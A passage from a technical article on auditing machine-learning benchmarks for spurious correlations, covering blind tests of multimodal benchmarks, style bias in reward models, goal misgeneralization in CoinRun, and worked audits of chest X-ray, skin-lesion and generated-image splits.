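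Researchers still use CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on backgrounds. That is likely for many CLIP models, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much they rely on backgrounds. For CLIP models trained on LAION, which is public, an auditor could also check the missing step directly by sampling a few hundred images captioned "vulture" and counting how often each background appears.

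### Multimodal questions without the images

Many benchmarks for models that answer questions about images or videos have only a test set. The usual check is a *blind test*, the multimodal version of a partial-input baseline, in which the model gets the question but not the image or video. This test measures what the model can already guess, but it misses patterns that a model could learn from similar questions.

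Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose using cross-validation to look for those patterns. They divide the test questions into five parts, fine-tune a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth, again without images. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option, and for numerical questions it measures how close the model's answer is. The table compares their language model, Qwen2-7B, before and after this training.

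| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (questions about images, such as which object is closer) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

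VSI-Bench generates most of its questions from templates, and the answers are skewed. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Objects such as dishwashers vary little in size, so a model that has learned their typical size can estimate the size of a particular one without seeing it.

On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 before training, nearly the same as on MMStar. From a blind test alone, the two benchmarks would seem about equally safe, but training raised the score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. The opposite happened on MMMU, where GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, although the cross-validated model learned little. GPT-4o probably relied on general knowledge.

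These patterns also affect ordinary models. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so it could have made nearly all of that gain without learning anything about videos. Relying on the cue raises that model's score on VSI-Bench, as it does at hospital B.

The gains depend on the scoring. On MMMU, the change is +5.4 points in accuracy but −0.7 points in the probability of the right option. On CV-Bench, the gain varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns. Several questions may concern the same room, so a random split could let the model learn about one question from another. Keeping each room's questions together lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

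As with other partial-input baselines, a large gain doesn't show that a particular model uses the pattern, and other cues may exist even if the gain is small. The cross-validated model was also trained on answers that are normally withheld from a tested model. An auditor should therefore run the tested model with and without the images as well.

### Style against substance in reward models

A *reward model* scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chat models. They usually train the reward model on pairs of responses in which a person or an automated system has marked the preferred one. If better answers also tend to be longer and neatly formatted, the reward model may learn to score length and formatting. It could then do well on a benchmark that pairs good answers from a strong language model with poor ones from a weak model, since those answers may differ in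 style too.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the same model, GPT-4o, to write both responses to most prompts. One response is right and the other contains an error, and each comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The benchmark compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the right response is more elaborate in three, and the wrong response is more elaborate in three. Style therefore doesn't predict the right answer overall. A model that always preferred the more elaborate response would score 100% when that response was right, 0% when it was wrong, and 50% on average.

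| Reward model | Right response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate | First minus third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% | 55.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

These results date from 2024, so they are useful for understanding the test but not for judging current reward models. Skywork's 46.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing, but its 74.7% when the styles matched shows that it wasn't choosing at random. On the probit scale, the more elaborate style affected its choices about as much as correctness did.

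Liu and colleagues call the third column of percentages "hard accuracy" and use it to measure resistance to style. SOLAR has the highest value among the 20 leading models they list, but it does better when the right response is plainer, so it seems to favor plain responses. The difference in the last column measures reliance on style better, since it is near zero for a model that ignores style and shows the direction of any preference.

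The style control isn't perfect. In the chat questions, detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens (words or parts of words) and detailed right ones 351, so a preference for length lowers accuracy even when the styles nominally match. Shortening a response can also remove the sentence that contained the error. An auditor should have people check the rewritten versions as well as the originals.

The benchmark's practical value is less certain than its design. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 ($p=0.07$) between reward models' scores on RM-Bench and the performance of chat models trained with them. That is higher than the 0.21 for an earlier benchmark, RewardBench, but Liu and colleagues tested only four reward models, too few to support calling the correlation strong, as they do.

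### CoinRun and the difference between goals and skill

An agent can fail a test because it learned the wrong goal or because it can't carry out the actions needed to reach the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed how to separate these failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, but in a random accessible place in testing. In the tests, the agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

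The coin's position is the spurious feature here, and the coin itself is the core feature. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the training data don't favor either policy. The test shows which one the learning algorithm produced.

Average reward is not enough to show this, as two invented agents illustrate.

| Agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
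|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Second | 60% | 2% | 38% |

Both agents earn the same reward. The first usually survives but often ignores the coin, while the second almost always takes the coin if it survives. More practice at jumping might fix the second agent, but would only make the first reach the wrong place more reliably. Langosco and colleagues counted the two failures separately, measuring deaths and stuck agents on levels like those in training, and missed coins on levels where the coin was placed randomly.

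The first agent's 60% also needs a baseline, because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated this baseline by computing how many coins an agent would collect if it treated them as invisible. If the baseline were 55%, the first agent would hardly be pursuing coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found that an ordinary agent beat its baseline by 3.63%, and noted that the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. The baseline agent should therefore be as good at surviving as the agent under test.

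Measuring an agent's skill on training levels doesn't show that it can reach the coin in a test level. A coin on a high platform may require a jump that the agent never had to practice, so an agent that pursued the coin but couldn't reach it would count as pursuing the wrong goal. An auditor can check whether the agent at least turns toward the coin, or limit the test to coins that the agent can reach with moves it practiced in training.

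Changing another feature can reveal which wrong goal the agent has. Each level ended at a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than going right. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer meant "yellow" or "line", so the benchmark has to specify the core feature in advance.

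Agents missed far fewer coins in testing when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the level. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images have a conflicting background, yet ordinary networks still rely on the background. The share of conflicting examples therefore doesn't show by itself whether a model will learn the cue, so an auditor has to train agents on the actual mix of levels.

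The same counts would work for an agent built on a pretrained language model. Suppose developers train an agent to repair software on tasks where the fault is always in the most recently edited file. The test should place the same fault sometimes in that file and sometimes in another. If the agent repairs the fault when it is in the recent file, but otherwise makes competent yet irrelevant changes to that file, it has probably learned to rely on which file was edited last instead of recognizing the fault. If it fails in both cases, the result shows only that it can't repair the fault.

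## Reaching a verdict and repairing the split

Suppose a benchmark's makers claim that a model trained on an archive of chest X-rays will score worse at a new hospital if it relies on chest drains than if it uses only the lung. In the archive, drains appear in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others. Three hospitals, D, E and F, could supply the test X-rays. Their rates differ from those of A, B and C.

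### A complete audit

The auditor first lists the cues worth checking. The checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends flagging anything that could not plausibly cause the diagnosis but may accompany it because of how the clinic works, such as a particular instrument. A drain fits that description.

The auditor then counts the drains and trains a drain-only model, a lung-only model and an ordinary network on the archive. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of collapsed lungs the model gets right and the share of other films it gets right. Guessing gives 50% whatever the mix of labels, so a change in how common collapsed lungs are can't move the score by itself. In the archive, the drain-only model gets

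$$\frac{80\%+95\%}{2}=87.5\%.$$

To make every number computable, we assume that the lung gives a graded signal with normally distributed noise, that this signal alone is right 78% of the time for each label at every hospital, and that its noise is unrelated to drains. We also assume that the ordinary network learns the best way to combine the two features. A drain then multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 16, and its absence divides them by 4.75.

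| Auditor's record | Hospital D | Hospital E | Hospital F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drains among collapsed lungs | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| Drains among other films | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Drain-only model | 87.5% | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| Lung-only model | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary network | 90.0% | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary minus lung-only | +12.0 | −5.7 | +1.7 |
| Verdict with 500 films per label | Does not test reliance | Tests reliance | Undetermined |

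Following the drain raises a model's score at hospital D and lowers it at hospital E, so of these two only E can expose the reliance. The correlation doesn't reverse at E, where drains are still four times as common in films of collapsed lungs as in other films. An auditor looking only for reversals would therefore have passed over E.

With 500 films per label, the auditor can't tell whether F penalizes reliance on the drain. The drain-only model scores eight points below the lung-only model at F, but the ordinary network also uses the lung, and its expected score is slightly above the lung-only model's. The difference between the ordinary network and the lung-only model has a standard error of about 1.5 points. About 1,700 films per label would bring the expected difference to two standard errors. Retraining with several random seeds would add further variation, which the record should include.

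The other checks rule out competing explanations. The lung-only model scores the same everywhere, so E's films aren't harder and its doctors don't seem to label them differently. The ordinary network detects 99% of collapsed lungs when the film shows a drain and 41% when it doesn't. It correctly clears 96% of films with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain, but only 15% of those with a drain and no collapsed lung. Adding or removing a drain would change its diagnosis on about 70% of films, so it relies on drains.

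Edited films are less useful here for showing what the reliance costs. If the auditor assigned drains at random to the films from E, the ordinary network's score would fall from 72.3% to 67.1%, because the drains at E still point the right way slightly more often than not. After a reversal, the same edit would raise the score. **When a cue has only weakened, the auditor has to compare the ordinary network with the core-only model, because neutralizing the cue can lower accuracy even on a well-specified split.**

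The verdict for E would change to undetermined if the lung-only model scored close to 50% on E, or if nobody could label the drains reliably. The record should therefore state who labeled the drains, how the lung-only model was built and how the auditor chose the training settings.

### Choosing other environments

If the benchmark tests on D, the easiest repair is to test on E instead, which uses real films and leaves the training archive unchanged. However, the auditor can't control what else differs at E, and many benchmarks have few environments to choose from. In the NICO++ paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the usual practice of holding out one environment at a time as a compromise forced by that shortage.

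Adding more environments doesn't help if the cue has the same correlation with the label in all of them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) gives the example of patient positioning in X-rays. If sick patients lie down and healthy ones stand at every hospital, a model can rely on position instead of signs of disease and still pass every external test. The paper's remedy is to look for a population where the correlation is known not to hold, such as a ward that images everyone in the same position. Finding one requires knowledge of hospital practice, which can't be learned from the scores.

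### Resampling to create a reversal

When no suitable environment exists, an auditor can divide the available images so that the cue predicts one label in training and the other in testing. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues did this with photographs of skin lesions in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), and called the resulting training and test data *trap sets*. The task is to tell melanoma from benign lesions, and the cues are seven image artifacts, including rulers, hair and the dark corners left by the lens.

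A bias level between 0 and 1 sets the probability that the procedure places an image deliberately instead of at random. These are some of the correlations between artifact and diagnosis at bias levels 0 and 1.

| Artifact | Training, level 0 | Test, level 0 | Training, level 1 | Test, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
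| Hair | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Skin patches | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

Only five of the seven artifacts have opposite correlations in the two sets, although Bissoto and colleagues describe the correlations as opposite without exception. The correlation for gel bubbles barely changes. The correlation for patches keeps its direction and is stronger in the test set, so a model that relied on patches would benefit. The procedure can't reverse this many correlations at once, so each artifact needs its own verdict.

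At level 1, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.58, close to chance. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the skin around each test lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame, the same kind of network scored above 0.72 without retraining. It had therefore learned a good deal about lesions, but something in the surroundings had been overriding the lesion features. This is strong evidence that the split penalizes reliance on the surroundings. Adding group DRO in training, with groups defined by artifacts and label, raised the AUC only to 0.74.

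The gains mostly did not carry over to four outside collections. The full procedure helped consistently on one and did worse than ordinary training on the other three. Group DRO alone helped on another collection and, when the training bias was high, on a third. The two collections with the clearest gains contained artifacts also present in training, dark corners in one and ink markings in the other. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to avoid known artifacts rather than to prefer clinically meaningful features. A trap set can therefore be a sound test of reliance on the cues it reverses and still provide little evidence about reliance on other cues.

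Resampling also shrinks the test set. Suppose hospital D has 500 films per label and the auditor wants to reproduce the drain rates of hospital E. Only 100 of D's collapsed lungs have no drain, which limits the test set to 125 collapsed lungs. The standard error of the comparison rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the expected 5.7-point penalty would be only a little over two standard errors. Those 100 films may also show smaller collapses that needed no treatment, in which case the lung-only model would do worse on them too.

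Moving unusual images into the test set also strengthens the correlation in the remaining training images. For rulers, it rises from 0.14 to 0.35. The repaired benchmark therefore evaluates a model trained on data more biased than the original archive. A moderate bias level keeps the training data closer to the original, but penalizes reliance on the correlation less.

### Generating images with set correlations

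Image generators make it possible to set the correlation in a benchmark exactly. *Spawrious* contains 152,064 generated photographs of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. Stable Diffusion generated each image from a text template filled in with a breed, fur color, pose, place and time of day. A second model captioned the images, and *Spawrious* kept only those whose captions contained the expected keywords. The paper's example keyword, "dog", would remove images without a dog but not images of the wrong breed.

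In the *one-to-one* splits, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all breeds share a neutral background. A model that used only the background would be right on about 94% of the pooled training images. In the test data of the easy and hard versions, every breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training, so the same model would score zero. In the medium version, the test corgis, which make up a quarter of the test images, appear on snow, a background that is unfamiliar rather than misleading because it is absent from that version's training images.

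In the *many-to-many* splits, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap them with the other two breeds in testing. The background alone narrows the choice to two breeds in training, but those are the wrong two in testing.

A 50-layer network trained by ERM scored between 53% and 84% on the six test sets, despite near-perfect ID accuracy. Its mistakes followed the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version, the test dachshunds appear on snow, and the network most often took them for Labradors, which had appeared on snow in training.

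The difficulty labels are less trustworthy. Spawrious assigned them by how badly an ERM model did on candidate combinations of breed and background, some of them found by random search. Picking the combinations with the lowest scores exaggerates the difficulty, and the order didn't hold for the larger network, which scored 53.1% on the medium many-to-many split and 58.7% on the hard one.

A useful control would be a network trained on equal numbers of every breed on every background. Such a training set is easy to build with generated images, and the result would show how much of the drop comes from breeds that the generator draws poorly in unusual places. The main weakness is that these models will not be used on generated dogs in practice, and a method that handles an obvious cue, such as a snowy background, may fail on a faint one created by hospital routine. *An Empirical Framework for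 Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* adds artificial shifts and biased sampling to real patient data, which keeps the clinical features realistic and the cue under control.

### Events that changed a correlation

Sometimes an outside event changes the correlation. Suppose a hospital used portable X-ray machines only for its sickest patients until 2020, then used them for everyone during the pandemic to limit infection. The look of a portable film would then no longer predict serious illness. A split by date would test reliance on that cue using real films from a single hospital.

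*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) splits supply-chain records by date in this way. The training data end before February 2020, the validation data run to July, and the test data come from later. Using an outside event to set the dates makes it harder for researchers to pick ones that suit their method. But the pandemic changed many things at once, so a drop in performance after July 2020 could come from altered demand, new suppliers or a cue that stopped working. At the hospital, it would also have brought in patients with a new lung disease, and the core features might have changed meaning. The split would need the same counts and reference models as any other. A narrower event, such as the replacement of one machine, would be easier to interpret.

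Generated and resampled data are better for testing whether a method can remove reliance on a named cue. They can't show how often that cue causes problems in practice; measuring that requires data from real environments or natural events. A benchmark meant to support both claims should include both kinds of test and report their results separately.

### Averaging over splits that test different things

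Averaging a sound split's results with those from other splits can hide a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. Averaged over hospitals D and E, the ordinary network scores 81.1% and the lung-only model 78.0%. The ordinary network comes out ahead because it gains more from relying on drains at D than it loses at E.

Averaging can also hide differences between splits within Spawrious. With the 50-layer network, IRM's average over the six splits is 1.8 points above ERM's, but IRM leads by 14.8 points on the medium many-to-many split and trails by 7.7 on the easy one. Ye and colleagues found the same problem across benchmarks with two kinds of shift, where methods that did well on one kind showed limitations on the other. According to Stanford HAI, the audit of misspecified benchmarks produced a general warning against averaging across datasets. The remedy is to give each split its own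 row, with its verdict, and to average only over splits that test reliance on the same cue.

### Choosing models on the wrong validation data

Validation data that share the training data's spurious correlation can also undermine a sound split. Suppose a method has two settings, one of which gives the ordinary network and the other the lung-only model. The ordinary network scores 12 points higher on held-out films from the archive, so a researcher who chooses by validation accuracy will submit it, and it will score 72.3% at E. The benchmark will then show no benefit from a method that could have removed the reliance. *SpurBreast* has this problem because its validation scans have the same correlation as its training scans. On Spawrious, validation accuracy is so close to 100% that it is also of little use for choosing between settings.

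Validation films from a different hospital may still select the model that relies on drains. At F, where drains are a much weaker cue, the ordinary network would still be expected to score 1.7 points higher than the lung-only model. Validation data will select for reliance on drains unless that reliance lowers a model's validation score. Films from E would select the lung-only model, but using them for both validation and testing leaks information about the test into model selection.

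A benchmark could reserve a second hospital like E for validation, and it should then state this as part of the split. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly consider an algorithm incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Many users won't have such a hospital, so the table should also include results with settings chosen on ordinary held-out data. Bissoto and colleagues rejected a validation set with balanced artifacts as unrealistic and validated on a random part of the biased training data. Choosing settings with test information instead raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.77.

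Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of leak in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They trained networks on three environments and tested them on three others, using DomainNet (pictures in six styles) and NICO++. Choosing settings by accuracy on one test environment, instead of on held-out training data, raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When they had to use the same settings for all three test environments, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%. They recommend testing every trained model on several environments.

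These leaks are small compared with the 16 points that IRM gained on Colored MNIST from the oracle rule. One likely reason is that on DomainNet and NICO++ the settings that do well on the training environments also do well on the others, so oracle selection gains little. The leak should be largest on a well-specified split, where the two groups of environments favor different settings. Using several test environments can also backfire if they differ in kind. For example, an oracle that had to choose one model for both D and E would choose the ordinary network.

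### Pretraining as a second source of training data

Yu and colleagues also examined the influence of ImageNet pretraining. They compared retraining only the last layer of a pretrained 50-layer network with retraining all of it. Retraining only the last layer relies mostly on pretrained features, while retraining the whole network lets it learn much more from the benchmark's training data.

| Test data | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
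|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | Images with labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | Images with labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | Images with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| OfficeHome, average | Images only (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |

On photographs that resemble ImageNet, training more than the last layer did not improve scores. Yu and colleagues infer that the scores there come mostly from pretraining, and call this a leak of test information. They recommend pretraining without labels, or not pretraining at all, because the advantage of training only the last layer then disappears. This is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because features learned without labels may be harder for a single layer to use, whether or not they contain information about the test images.

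The choice of pretraining also changed the rankings of ten methods. With MoCo-v2, the method RSC, which suppresses a network's most predictive features during training, rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. Rankings from networks trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with those from labeled pretraining and 0.58 with those from MoCo-v2. With only ten methods, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.44 to 0.77 and −0.08 to 0.89, so the difference could be due to chance. Some differences in rank also mean very little, since the methods ranked second to sixth with a vision transformer were within 0.2 points of one another.

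Pretraining can change the verdict of a reliance audit. A network whose pretraining gave it good features for the lung may rely less on chest drains, while one pretrained on other X-rays may already have learned to rely on them. The auditor should therefore start the ordinary network from the same pretrained weights as the methods under comparison, and repeat the audit when the benchmark's users switch to new weights.
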